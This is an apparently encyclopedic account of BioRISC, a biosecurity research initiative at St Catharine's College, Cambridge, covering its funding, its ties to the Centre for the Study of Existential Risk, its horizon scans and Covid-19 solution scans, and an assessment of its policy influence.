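# BioRISC: the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge

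## How BioRISC was set up at St Catharine's College, and who pays for it

The Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's (BioRISC) is a research group at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. Its members gather scientific evidence about biological threats and try to get it to policymakers. They launched the initiative in 2019 with money from a private charity, the David and Claudia Harding Foundation. Biosecurity means protecting people, animals, plants and the environment from biological harm, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. In political debate the word usually brings to mind pandemics and biological weapons, but BioRISC's members also include invasive species. The group's two senior scientists are a conservation biologist and a zoologist.

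### A college project in a university city

Cambridge has 31 colleges. St Catharine's College's *Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2024 describes each as an independent, self-governing body with its own property and income. St Catharine's is a registered charity whose trustees are the members of its Governing Body. Its income comes from student fees, rents and meals, conferences, investments and donations. The University provides lectures and laboratories and examines the students, while the college admits them, houses them and teaches them in small groups. Many academics work for a University department and are also elected fellows of a college.

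Colleges support research, but mostly in small ways. The trustees list junior fellowships, travel and conference grants, seminars, visits by outside scholars and help with publicity. BioRISC is instead a standing research programme with its own director and a policy remit, and outsiders easily mistake it for a University one. The University has done little to prevent this. Its *Predicting and responding to future biosecurity threats to the UK* (2022) calls the project "Cambridge's Biosecurity Research Initiative" and does not mention the college.

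BioRISC works closely with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which does belong to the University. CSER is an interdisciplinary centre that studies risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and ways to reduce them.

The political occasion for BioRISC was the first UK Biological Security Strategy, which the government published in July 2018. Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022), in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy*, explain that ministers meant to bring together in one document, for the first time, the work on biological hazards going on across government. The strategy aimed to understand, prevent, detect and respond to these hazards, and it made commitments at home and abroad. In March 2022, Hobson and colleagues, writing jointly for CSER, BioRISC and researchers at three other universities, complained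 that the UK still had no national body to lead on biological security.

### From a letter in *Nature* to a launch in Parliament

In 2019 four people connected with the new initiative published a letter in *Nature* titled "Brexit threatens biosecurity". They were Des Browne, a former defence secretary who sits in the House of Lords as Lord Browne of Ladyton; David Aldridge, a Cambridge professor of zoology; Catherine Rhodes, who works on the international governance of biological risks; and William Sutherland, a Cambridge professor of conservation biology. The letter linked biosecurity, a specialist subject, to Britain's departure from the European Union, which was then the dominant question in British politics.

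On 15 May 2019, Browne told the House of Lords about the setting up of BioRISC during a debate on biosecurity. He argued that the 2018 strategy showed the subject deserved attention, since governments publish national strategies only when a threat merits one. Lord Gardiner of Kimble, replying for the government, said that Defra, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, was "fully engaged" and that he looked forward to a July debate at the college in which Nicola Spence, the Chief Plant Health Officer, would take part.

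St Catharine's College reported the exchange as an encouraging sign that the government recognised the project's significance "after just a few months". That reading is generous, since Gardiner promised BioRISC no money and no formal role in policy. The only concrete thing he mentioned was that an official would attend an event.

Spence sat on the panel at BioRISC's launch, held at the Houses of Parliament on 16 July 2019. CSER's *BioRISC*, a notice for the invitation-only event, describes it as also marking the first anniversary of the UK strategy. CSER also called the initiative timely because of the growing international discussion of genome editing, synthetic biology and gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population).

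The college recorded the proceedings in *Biosecurity*. Sarah Mukherjee, chief executive of the Crop Protection Organisation, moderated. Spence sat on the panel with John Aston, chief scientific adviser at the Home Office, and Kerry McCarthy, an MP who had been shadow environment secretary and served on two environmental select committees. The academics on the panel were Austin Burt, an evolutionary geneticist at Imperial College, and Helen Roy of the Centre for Ecology and Hydrology, who was co-chairing an international assessment of invasive species. The panel took questions from politicians, academics and pupils from two London schools. An expert workshop followed the next day.

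At the reception afterwards, Browne said he hoped BioRISC would improve collaboration between policy makers and researchers. Sutherland thanked the Harding Foundation for its funding and described what the group would study and how. Addressing academics' reputation for living in ivory towers, he said those working on BioRISC wanted to be useful and invited the policy makers present to work with them.

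### What the group studies, and why it takes such different threats together

St Catharine's College gives BioRISC's purpose as providing "cutting edge, evidence-based information about existing and emerging biological security risks" and about ways to intervene. Hobson and colleagues describe a broader objective of exploring ways to link science and policy, "especially in biosecurity". Similarly, Sutherland said in *BioRISC policy* (2021), a St Catharine's College newsletter article, that the group focuses on helping policy professionals to understand science, and scientists to understand policy. The two aims are compatible, but the information on threats should be judged by its quality, and the work on linking science and policy by evidence that officials use it.

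At the launch, Sutherland named four areas: bioengineering, invasive species, bioterrorism and emerging diseases. Most institutions keep these apart, and an ecologist who studies mussels in a reservoir has little reason to meet an official who worries about bioterrorism. BioRISC's founders thought such people should meet, and the college gives several arguments for this.

To find out whether biological defences fail in similar ways whatever the threat, BioRISC set about drawing fault trees, diagrams that start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the failures that could lead to it. For an invasive animal to establish itself in British rivers, for example, it must arrive, escape notice and spread before anyone removes it. A tree for a new human disease would have some of the same branches. Where the same failure appears in several trees, a remedy that works in one field may be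 worth trying in another, and money spent on preventing that failure may protect against more than one threat.

The college also argues that action in one area affects others, and it credits the 2018 strategy with recognising this. For example, a government that restricts the trade in live animals to stop a disease might also close a route for invasive species.

Vilà and colleagues set out a biological argument too, in a 2021 review in *BioScience*. According to St Catharine's College's summary, invasive species and emerging infections are both associated with environmental degradation and global change. Both do most damage in communities that lack defences because they have never been exposed to anything similar. Invaders can also weaken their hosts and make them more vulnerable to disease. Vilà and colleagues concluded that epidemiologists and invasion ecologists should work together under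 what they call "One Biosecurity".

These arguments do not support all four areas equally well. The parallel between invasions and infections is close because they share underlying ecology, but it is much less relevant to bioterrorism. An attacker can study the defences and choose a way round them, so past accidents and natural outbreaks are a poor guide to which failure will come next, though detection and response might still have a good deal in common. The college's overview described common failure points as something the group aimed to identify, and the team was still developing the fault trees at the time. The group therefore adopted its broad definition of biosecurity before it had established that the four areas shared failure points.

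The four areas also share methods, each of which can be applied to a mussel or a microbe. In a horizon scan, researchers look for issues that are not yet widely noticed. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect, compare and rank the judgements of many specialists. Evidence synthesis combines the results of many studies on one question, and a solution scan aims to list every option for dealing with a problem. BioRISC's researchers brought much of this with them from conservation. Hobson and colleagues cite their earlier syntheses of evidence on managing wetlands and farmland as the model for what could be done in biosecurity.

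### Who belongs to BioRISC, and who employs them

Hobson and colleagues list Sutherland as director in March 2022 and give the posts that most of the people below held then. Browne's details come from the college, and Rhodes's come from a profile on a University of Cambridge site.

| Person | Role in BioRISC | College position | University post |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Sutherland | Director | Environment Fellow, St Catharine's | Miriam Rothschild Professor of Conservation Biology |
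| David Aldridge | Member | Fellow, St Catharine's | Professor of Zoology |
| Des Browne | Member | Fellow Commoner, St Catharine's | None listed |
| Catherine Rhodes | Senior Research Associate | None listed | Head of CSER |
| Rebecca Smith | Member | None listed | Senior Research Associate, Department of Zoology |
| Silviu Petrovan | Member | None listed | Research Associate, Department of Zoology |
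| Alec Christie | Associate | Henslow Research Fellow, Downing College | None listed |

Sutherland and Aldridge link the college to the University. Both hold University chairs, and both have been Fellows of St Catharine's and members of its Governing Body, so BioRISC's two senior scientists were among the trustees of the charity that hosts it. Sutherland had been a Fellow since 2008, more than ten years before the launch, so the college did not have to recruit a director from outside. It probably did not have to pay a director's salary either, since the University pays its professors.

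Browne's only tie is to the college. It described him as an Honorary Fellow in its report of the May 2019 debate and as a Fellow Commoner two years later. Both accounts date the connection to 2019, the year of the launch. He is not among the trustees in the reports for 2023–24 and 2024–25. He brought a seat in Parliament and access to ministers. The college lists his speeches and questions on BioRISC's subjects, and his discussions with ministers and officials in several departments.

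Most of the research staff were based outside St Catharine's. Smith and Petrovan held posts in the Department of Zoology, and Christie had a fellowship at a different college. Hobson and colleagues add that BioRISC works closely with two groups in that department, the Conservation Evidence team, which collects and summarises studies of what works in conservation, and the Invasive Species Group. Much of BioRISC's working capacity therefore came from a University department, while its name, donor and parliamentary connection came through the college.

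This arrangement is cheap and quick to set up because the initiative can draw on existing people, methods and databases. It also means that most of the group's expertise is in ecology, conservation or zoology, where five of the seven people in the table work. Rhodes covers the governance of biotechnology and biological weapons, and Browne has experience in defence. None of the seven holds a post in medicine or epidemiology, so the group depended heavily on outside collaborators for emerging diseases.

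### The Harding gift

All the acknowledgements name the same donor, the David and Claudia Harding Foundation. Sutherland thanked it at the launch, St Catharine's College thanked it again in July 2021, and Hobson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that its generosity had made the initiative possible. None of them states the size of the gift or how many years it would last, and none names a second funder. The college's trustees do not mention BioRISC in their account of the year's research for 2023–24, or in the one in their *Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* for 2024–25.

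BioRISC's money seems to come, through the foundation, from a single alumnus of the college, David Harding. He took his degree in natural sciences at St Catharine's in 1982 and went on to found the Winton Group, an investment firm, according to Varsity's *Cambridge receives one of the largest donations in its history, of £100m*. He and Claudia Harding are two of the foundation's three trustees. The charity-register entry for *The David and Claudia Harding Foundation* lists its main business as academic scholarships and fellowships, and states that it does not respond to unsolicited requests. Its accounts for 2020 show that it had no employees that year and that Harding donated £25 million to it, after £53.9 million the year before.

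One entry in those accounts may concern BioRISC. The David and Claudia Harding Foundation (2020) reports that it owed St Catharine's College £333,334 in promised donations at the end of 2019 and nothing at the end of 2020, but it does not state what the money was for.

The foundation records a gift spread over several years in full when it commits to it, unless the gift carries a condition within the foundation's control. Its list of new grants for 2019 has no entry for St Catharine's, and its donations under £50,000 that year totalled only £24,771. It must therefore have promised the £333,334 before 2019, along with any other sizeable gift to BioRISC that it recorded this way. This is consistent with the college's remark in May 2019 that the project was a few months old. The amount is what would remain of £1 million after two payments of £333,333, which suggests a three-year gift, but it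 also equals two payments of £166,667, as in a gift of £500,000. Harding, as an alumnus, could also have been supporting something else at the college. The entry is the best available clue to the scale of BioRISC's funding, but it does not establish BioRISC's budget.

The Hardings' foundation also made a much larger gift to Cambridge at nearly the same time, but there is no evidence that BioRISC's money came out of it. In early 2019 the foundation gave £100 million to the University, and St Catharine's College announced that £25 million of it would go to the college. Varsity reported that £79 million of the total would pay for doctoral scholarships and that most of the rest would go to undergraduates. The college described its own share as funding for student support. The foundation's accounts list the £100 million as a grant to the University and the £333,334 owed to St Catharine's separately.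 The Hardings had earlier given £20 million to the Cavendish Laboratory, the University's physics department, for a programme on the physics of sustainability.

It is harder to establish whether the foundation renewed its support. The Charity Commission's *Financial history The David and Claudia Harding Foundation* puts its total spending in 2021 at about £137,000. Because the foundation records the full amount of a grant when it promises it, it cannot have made BioRISC a large unconditional promise that year. It spent between £945,000 and £1.34 million in each of the next three years. Those totals could include a new grant to BioRISC, but they are not broken down by recipient.

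## How BioRISC works with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

BioRISC and CSER share people, methods and several publications, but no public source documents a formal agreement between them. St Catharine's College says that BioRISC "collaborates closely" with CSER, and the University of Cambridge used the same words in 2022. On its biological risk page, CSER says only that several of its members "work closely with BioRISC". None of these descriptions mentions a shared budget or a joint board. When Hobson and colleagues wrote to the Cabinet Office on behalf of both bodies in 2022, they listed a separate director for each. The link is informal and depends on which colleagues hold which posts.

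### Where the two remits overlap

CSER is older than BioRISC. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, started it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. CSER's *About us* lists biological risk among the centre's subjects, alongside environmental risk, artificial intelligence and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

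CSER chooses its topics by severity because it is concerned with extinction and collapse, whereas BioRISC's members will take on almost any biological harm. St Catharine's College lists among the members' work a review of how to control ten invasive plants and a formal risk assessment of the quagga mussel for the European Union. None of these species could bring down a civilisation. Ash dieback, an invasive tree disease, would also fall short of CSER's threshold, even though it may cost the UK £15 billion over a century. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) cite this forecast in *80 questions for UK biological security*, the two bodies' main joint paper.

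BioRISC and CSER both cover pandemics and the misuse of engineered organisms. CSER also studies the regulation of genetically modified organisms, military investment in biotechnology and outbreaks of unknown cause. It mentions BioRISC only when discussing methods for spotting new developments and risks early.

Structured expert judgement is a sensible area for BioRISC and CSER to cooperate on. BioRISC's researchers drew on more than 200 publications to combine the results of trials on invasive plant control. Nobody can run trials on the collapse of civilisation, so CSER's researchers have to rely more on the judgement of experts, which Sutherland had spent years organising in conservation.

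Evidence synthesis has also linked BioRISC and CSER in at least one case. CSER lists a paper on a "living bibliography" of existential risk, built with crowdsourcing and machine learning. The first author is Gorm Shackelford, who worked on machine learning for BioRISC, and the co-authors include Sutherland and several CSER researchers. The bibliography collects writing about extreme risks, but it cannot provide the kind of trial results that make a review of plant control useful.

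### The people who connect them

Catherine Rhodes was the strongest link between BioRISC and CSER. Her PhD was funded by a Bradford project to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and she worked at Manchester University from 2008 to 2015. According to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, she then spent three years as an academic project manager at CSER and was its executive director from 2019 to 2021. A profile by CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, lists her as CSER's executive director and a senior research associate at BioRISC at the same time. She is now an affiliate of both.

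Luke Kemp, a research associate at CSER, is the first author of the two largest joint papers. The first two addresses on one of them are CSER and BioRISC, followed by the second author's company, which implies that Kemp listed both affiliations.

Lalitha Sundaram and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER both helped to choose the experts for the two papers, but there is no record of either holding a post at BioRISC. Sundaram has researched biological risk at CSER since 2017, according to the CV in European Forum Alpbach's *PhD Lalitha SUNDARAM*. Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's acting director by March 2022.

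The ties in the other direction are looser. CSER's *Lord Browne of Ladyton* lists no post at the centre for Des Browne and links him to only one publication, the 80 questions. Sutherland had worked with CSER before BioRISC existed. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reported a CSER horizon scan that followed a procedure he and others had developed. He was the paper's last author and gave the Department of Zoology as his affiliation.

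### How 450 questions became 80

The 2018 UK Biological Security Strategy called for a strong science base but did not specify what research the country needed. The 80-questions exercise was meant to fill that gap. CSER and BioRISC ran it together, according to the press release *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021). The University of Cambridge's repository lists BioRISC's donor, the David and Claudia Harding Foundation, as the paper's funder. Because CSER's staff helped to lead the work, this is the closest thing on record to shared funding.

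Kemp and colleagues report that the process began with a panel of six: Sutherland, Aldridge and Browne from BioRISC, Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh from CSER, and Rhodes from both. On 6 April 2019 the panel invited 59 experts, and 41 accepted. They came from 12 universities, five government bodies, five other institutes, one business and Parliament. The organisers wanted officials to judge whether a question mattered for policy, and researchers to remove questions that scientists had already answered.

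Each participant had to consult colleagues and submit between five and 25 questions. Each question had to be answerable through a realistic research design and have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements. The instructions also asked for a subject, an intervention and a measurable outcome. The participants consulted another 168 experts, 60 of whom contributed questions directly. After the organisers merged overlapping questions, 450 remained in six categories.

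Voting opened on 24 June, and 32 participants marked their top 10% in any category they knew well enough to judge. Half voted in only one or two categories, but eight voted in all six, whose topics ranged from influenza genetics to invasive plants. Those eight cast 48 of the 103 ballots, with one ballot counted per person per category. The results only guided the discussion that followed, which limits how much those eight could have distorted the final list.

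On 17 July 2019, the day after BioRISC's launch in Parliament, 35 of the participants met in Cambridge. Members of the original panel led the sessions. In the morning, small groups cut and reworded questions in each category. In the afternoon, two larger groups sorted the remaining questions into gold, silver and bronze by how likely they were to make the final list. The groups sought consensus throughout and used majority voting only in the closing plenary.

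The plenary began with 80 gold questions, 47 silver and 46 bronze. Participants demoted ten gold questions to silver and one to bronze, then promoted eight silver questions and three bronze:

80 − 11 + 8 + 3 = 80

Sixty-nine of the final 80 questions had already reached gold in the smaller groups. The organisers regrouped the list under disease threats (18 questions), governance and policy (17), invasive alien species (15), securing against misuse (13), communication and behaviour change (11) and bioengineering (6). By these counts, the agenda is closer to BioRISC's broad remit than to CSER's.

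Some of the questions are practical, such as "What are the biological security risks from importing soil (including rooted plants)?" Another is how to run an effective quarantine and get people to comply with it. The participants chose that question only months before Covid-19 made it urgent. A third is whether different understandings of "biological security" could hinder coordination across government, a difficulty that also applies to BioRISC's own definition.

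### What the exercise could miss

The list depended on whom the panel invited and whom those people knew. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that no participant specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, although several had some experience in these areas. This seems to have affected the list, since only one of the 80 questions names antimicrobial resistance and none deals directly with preventing laboratory accidents. Kemp and colleagues say the panel deliberately recruited a large group from many disciplines, and they are confident that a comparably diverse group would reach similar results. They did not test this, but would welcome a repeat of the exercise in the UK.

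Participants in exercises like this also tend to prefer general questions to specific ones. The facilitators knew this and steered the groups towards a mix, but only partly succeeded. The final list includes "How do we manage 'information hazards'?" (information hazards are knowledge that could cause or enable harm) and "How do we best effect human behaviour change to enhance biological security?" Neither question has the measurable outcome that the instructions required, and a funder would have to rewrite both before funding research on them.

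For CSER, the exercise's most serious weakness is that it had no step for finding neglected questions about unlikely but very harmful events. Kemp and colleagues draw a remedy for future exercises from a review by Goodwin and Wright, who found that no forecasting method they examined did enough to anticipate such events. Goodwin and Wright suggested appointing devil's advocates to challenge the prevailing view.

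The voting rule helps explain the problem. A specialist could give a question only one vote, whether they thought it vital to human survival or just moderately useful. Questions therefore needed broad support to rank highly, and they also needed it to reach consensus at the workshop. Questions about extreme risks are likely to do badly under these conditions, because few people study those risks and there is little past experience to persuade others. A list produced this way can help officials prepare for familiar threats but still leave out what CSER most needs to know.

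Four of the disease questions mention influenza and none mentions coronaviruses, yet a coronavirus caused the next pandemic, Covid-19. Although the participants included a question about protecting people against unknown diseases, their specific questions were about the threat that experts already expected.

### The bioengineering scans of 2017 and 2020

On 9 October 2019, less than three months after the 80-questions workshop, some of the same organisers held another workshop in Cambridge to update CSER's earlier scan. There they tried using devil's advocates. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) published the results in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*.

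| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 38 |
| Geographical spread | UK and US | 13 countries on six continents |
| Workshop | November 2016 | October 2019 |
| Issues on the long list | 70 | 83 |
| Issues on the shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Final issues | 20 | 20 |
| Devil's advocates | None | Two while gathering issues, two others at the workshop |

Both scans worked in much the same way. Participants proposed issues and privately scored each one out of 1,000 for a combination of plausibility, novelty and impact. The organisers then standardised the scores by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that generous markers would not count for more than harsh ones. Participants discussed a shortlist and privately scored it again, and the issues with the highest average scores made the final list.

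The 2020 scan differs from the 80-questions exercise in two useful ways. Participants can use their scores to show that they think one issue is far more important than the rest, which a top-10% vote does not allow. The organisers also avoided seeking consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort individual judgements.

The scans differed most in their choice of experts. Wintle and colleagues had acknowledged that the first scan reflected the views of researchers in Britain and the United States. For the update, a recruiting panel that included Rhodes, Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh aimed for an even split between newcomers and people from the first scan. Nineteen of the 38 participants were new, and the newcomers included a higher proportion of social scientists. Kemp and colleagues concede that most participants still came from developed economies and that the group had too few people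 from industry, policy and the wider community.

The workshop was also less international than the full group. Thirteen people could not attend, which left no one from Peru, Zambia or Malaysia. Eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 before the second round of scoring, so participants who attended the discussion had much more influence than those who only sent in scores.

The 2020 issues differ substantially from those of 2017, but it is hard to say how much of the change came from the new experts. The organisers had also widened their definition of bioengineering, and there had been three years of new research. The wider definition alone added two issues that the earlier scan would have excluded, one on governing cognitive enhancement and the other on neuronal probes that could add new senses.

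The devil's advocates did well at getting their issues selected. Of the nine they proposed, six reached the shortlist and four the final 20, compared with about half and a quarter of all issues. But nine is a small sample, and their proposals were barely more obscure than the rest. On average, 68% of participants had already heard of them, against 70% for all issues. Kemp and colleagues get the figure down to 61% by leaving out the two best-known proposals, which is a generous way to count. The advocates were meant to find issues the group would otherwise overlook, and the group's approval of their proposals is weak evidence that they did.

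The final list ranges from pig organs for human transplants to drugs that governments might use to make a population more subservient. It also includes the growing influence of philanthropy on bioscience. Kemp and colleagues note that private donors can support unusual work for long periods, but without the accountability and oversight that the law often requires of public funding. Both points apply on a small scale to BioRISC, which has one known donor.

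St Catharine's College presents the 2020 scan as a BioRISC project that built on CSER's earlier scan, and CSER lists it among its own publications. The College also presents the 80 questions as BioRISC work, and CSER lists them as its own too. A comparison of the two bodies' output could therefore count these papers twice.

### The link in 2025 and 2026

CSER has since taken on new people in biosecurity, but their work has no visible connection with BioRISC. Charlotte Hammer, an infectious disease epidemiologist, joined as an assistant professor in January 2025 and founded a research group there, the IDEA Lab. None of the BioRISC members named in 2022 appears on her team, though her expertise in human disease, which BioRISC's members largely lacked, could make CSER and BioRISC better partners.

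On 30 May 2025 CSER advertised a 12-month research post, funded by a recent donation, on how AI might deliberately or accidentally affect biosecurity risk. The advertisement, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2025), does not mention BioRISC. By April 2026 Anthony Torres-Ruesta, who trained in infectious disease research, was a research associate at CSER and a member of Hammer's lab. He studies the use of AI in preparing for epidemics, including the risk of misuse and the effects on unequal health systems, according to Wolfson College's *Dr Anthony Torres-Ruesta*. His post and subject fit the advertisement, but no source confirms that he was hired through it.

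Sundaram now divides her time between CSER and the Centre for Pandemic Risk Management at CRASSH. Her projects include evaluating pandemic exercises, the intersection of biosecurity and AI, and "One Health Biosecurity", according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Lalitha Sundaram*. "One Health Biosecurity" sounds closest to BioRISC's interest in treating human, animal and environmental threats together.

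Her joint post also connects CSER with a newer and better-documented source of money. According to the University of Cambridge's *Far-sighted donation enables new initiative to address engineered pandemics*, CRASSH used a £5.25 million donation in 2024 to launch the Engineered Pandemics Risk Management Programme, which was meant to lead to a pandemic risk centre. Sundaram's centre appears to be the result. Nothing links the programme to BioRISC.

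CSER's page on biological risk still named BioRISC in October 2025. This is weak evidence that the two were still working together, because the page also listed a project on the lessons of Covid-19 as current and may have been out of date.

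## What BioRISC has produced since its launch, and what use has been made of it

By July 2021, two years after the launch, BioRISC's members had produced more than 30 peer-reviewed publications, according to St Catharine's College, Cambridge (2021). These include the 80 questions and the 2020 horizon scan, which the group made with CSER. Much of the other work consists of tools meant to get evidence to policymakers quickly. Nearly all the public claims about who used these tools come from the college or the researchers, who have an interest in the tools' success. A government document citing the work would be better evidence of use, since press coverage and downloads show only that people noticed it.

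### Ways to slow Covid-19

In March 2020 BioRISC's team began listing everything a society could do, short of drugs and vaccines, to slow the spread of the coronavirus. Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *A solution scan of societal options to reduce transmission and spread*. The team started with what it already knew, then searched research papers, government guidance and newspapers in at least seven languages, consulted other experts and asked for ideas on social media. It put a first list of 275 options online in April 2020, and press coverage brought in more suggestions from officials and the public. By August 2021 the list had grown to 519.

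*Study identifies 275 ways to reduce spread of coronavirus following lockdown* (St Catharine's College, Cambridge, 2020) describes very specific options, including opening parks to different age groups at different times and having petrol station attendants serve drivers in their cars. Schools could split classes into small groups whose teachers come in only one week in three.

The argument for such a long list is that people in charge of a problem often know only some of the options. Sutherland and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 92 conservation practitioners knew of 57% of the measures that a solution scan had found for a problem they were responsible for.

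Sutherland and colleagues say that they did not assess whether any of the 519 options worked, and warn that some might make things worse. If pubs close early, for example, customers may meet fewer people, or they may all crowd onto the street at once. The team left out only ideas with no credible basis, such as pulling down 5G masts.

The list is therefore the first stage of a longer process. A museum wanting to reopen might pick ten relevant options, such as timed tickets, one-way routes and removing the benches where groups gather. Its managers would then need to judge the cost, fairness and likely effect of each. The team built an online application to help users choose options, but judging them is harder. By the time the paper came out, researchers in Scotland had found that customers in bars often ignored one-way systems and seldom used hand sanitiser stations.

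Six of the 32 authors gave BioRISC as an affiliation. Others came from CSER, the Department of Zoology and institutions abroad. A few worked in medicine or public health, including Stefan Marciniak of the Cambridge Institute for Medical Research, who is also a fellow of St Catharine's. Two other charitable foundations, Arcadia and MAVA, funded the work alongside the Hardings' foundation, although their money may have been meant for the zoologists who took part.

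St Catharine's College reported in its July 2021 newsletter that more than 70 media outlets had covered the scan and that the Irish government had used it to plan for the end of lockdown. On its overview page, however, the college says that "a number of countries" used it for their Covid strategies. Sutherland and colleagues write that the scan had already contributed to decisions "around the world", but do not name any country or decision.

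Only the Irish claim is specific enough to check, but the college cites no Irish document, official or policy. The claim may well be true, since an official planning a reopening had good reason to read a free list of options. But many of the options were variations on distancing, masks and cleaning, which any government would have considered. To show influence, the college would have to identify something the Irish government did because of the list. When the first version came out, Sir Mark Welland, then Master of St Catharine's, said it contained much to help the UK government, but the college does not name the UK as a user in either of its later accounts.

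### Epidemics that start in animals

The team began its second scan, on preventing the next pandemic, in April 2020. Many people were then calling for bans on wildlife trade and on markets selling wild animals. In *Post COVID-19*, Petrovan, Aldridge and colleagues argue that such bans could cause hardship for people who depend on these animals, might be impossible to enforce on a large scale and would deal with only part of the problem. They cite an estimate that 60% of emerging disease events in humans come from animal pathogens, and that 72% of those originate in wildlife. On these figures, preventing all transmission from wildlife would still leave more than a quarter of the animal-borne events.

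The scan lists 161 options, arranged by stage of the animal trade: supply, transport and sale, and consumption. A further group covers what governments need to have in place, such as trained staff and international commitments. The scan covers livestock, pets and strays as well as wildlife, but only diseases that could spread quickly from person to person, which excludes rabies.

They compiled the list much as they had the Covid-19 one, from research, industry guidelines, position papers and expert opinion. In an account published by the University of Cambridge, the researchers say they worked with 23 other wildlife experts and veterinarians. The university says the same three foundations funded the work. Again, the researchers did not rank the options. They thought a full review of the evidence was better in principle but often took too long to be practical.

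People downloaded the draft more than 6,000 times in eight weeks, according to the college's newsletter. But in July 2020 the researchers wrote in Medical Xpress (*Reducing the risk of animal viruses jumping to humans*) that they were still exploring how to help policymakers turn the list into policy. *Post COVID-19*, a page on the website of the European veterinary body UEVH, summarises the scan and links to it. Public Health Scotland has a catalogue entry for the final paper by Petrovan and colleagues. These listings show that the scan reached relevant professionals, but not that anyone acted on it.

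### Fault trees and a database of experiments

BioRISC's best-described fault tree deals with aquatic invasive species in the UK. St Catharine's College reports the preliminary finding that the most effective way to reduce harmful invasions is to stop species reaching the country, followed by acting early once one has arrived. This matches the usual advice on invasive species, so it is plausible but not very surprising.

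The college does not explain how the team reached this result, and the shape of the tree alone may not be enough to produce it. Suppose an invader has to arrive, then escape notice, then spread, and the chances of each step, given the one before, are *a*, *b* and *c*. The chance of an invasion is then

*a* × *b* × *c*

Halving any one of the three halves the total. The team would need another reason to favour preventing arrival, such as evidence that border controls can cut *a* further or more cheaply than surveillance can cut *b*. Experts were to weigh the pathways, and the team would then map existing measures against them and look for gaps. Without those weights, an official could not use the tree to decide how to divide a budget.

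The college's newsletter lists "a set of fault trees for each of the main areas of biosecurity" among BioRISC's tools, while the college's overview describes the set as still in development. Neither names anyone outside the group who used any of the fault trees.

BioRISC's team built a website for evidence synthesis called Metadataset. In a traditional review, researchers choose which studies to combine and publish one set of results. Metadataset lets users make some of those choices themselves. A river manager, for example, could restrict the analysis to experiments in one country, or to a single treatment and outcome, and get a new result. The team described the tool in the journal *BMC Biology*.

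The main test of this approach within biosecurity was the group's data on invasive plants. According to the newsletter, querying the invasive species database can take as little as 20 minutes. This could save officials months, but the results would depend heavily on how many studies there were. The 200 or so publications cover ten plants, an average of about 20 each. A user who wants only British trials of one treatment on one plant might find two or three, or none. Because users choose the studies, they can also keep adjusting the filters until they get the answer they want, which is harder to do in a published review with a fixed protocol.

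When the college described the plant work, the team had published a protocol and was still writing the review. In September 2019 the researchers responded to a Defra consultation on managing widespread invasive species. They complained that Defra had proposed few specific methods, and described the evidence they were collecting on the same plants. The college does not report whether Defra changed its plans.

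Officials sought David Aldridge's expertise. In December 2019 he led the freshwater team in a Defra-funded scan for species that might threaten British wildlife. In August 2020, a month after the invitation to assess the quagga mussel for the European Union, he and Belinda Gallardo worked on a review of ways to manage it for the International Union for Conservation of Nature. These commissions are better evidence of demand than downloads, because someone with a decision to make asked for the work. But they are hard to credit to BioRISC, because Aldridge was already a professor of zoology and might have received them anyway.

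### Parliament and the weapons convention

BioRISC's members sent two pieces of written evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy on 9 September 2019, one about how universities and companies could support policy and the other about the international governance of biosecurity. In January 2021 they submitted evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and planning, and Catherine Rhodes appeared before it the following month. According to St Catharine's College, Des Browne, with support from BioRISC colleagues, also took part in discussions about setting up a joint committee inquiry into biosecurity.

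That last contribution could matter more than the written evidence, because ministers must respond to an inquiry. But committees receive evidence from many people, so submitting it does not prove that anyone used it. The college does not quote any recommendation that either committee took from BioRISC.

Browne also raised BioRISC's subjects in the Lords chamber. In June and July 2020 he brought up the National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, and the absence of the ministerial committee on threats and hazards. He also asked about pandemic insurance and about *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees and other plants. According to the college, he brokered talks with Pool Re, a partnership between government and insurers that covers losses from terrorism, which led to a major conference in 2021. These activities drew attention to BioRISC's subjects,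 but Browne had the standing to raise them without the support of a research group.

A workshop on new ways of governing biosecurity, which Sam Weiss Evans led and BioRISC helped to run and fund, had a more easily traced result. Evans and colleagues published an article from it in *Science* in 2020, arguing that governments should treat biosecurity rules as experiments, compare them and share what works. The college, citing the document and paragraph number, reports that the United States mentioned this approach in a working paper for a meeting of experts under the Biological Weapons Convention.

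This is the best-documented case of influence that the college reports, because a government referred to the article and anyone can look up the reference. The influence is still small, since a mention in a working paper does not commit the United States to anything, and BioRISC contributed to the article only by supporting a workshop that someone else led.

### The proposal for a national coordinating body

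BioRISC and CSER's March 2022 submission to the Cabinet Office had 11 authors, five of whom belonged to BioRISC or were associated with it. Tom Hobson of CSER led the writing. Cambridge's repository marks the submission as "peer-reviewed", which is an odd label for evidence to a government department and a reason to treat simple counts of peer-reviewed output with care.

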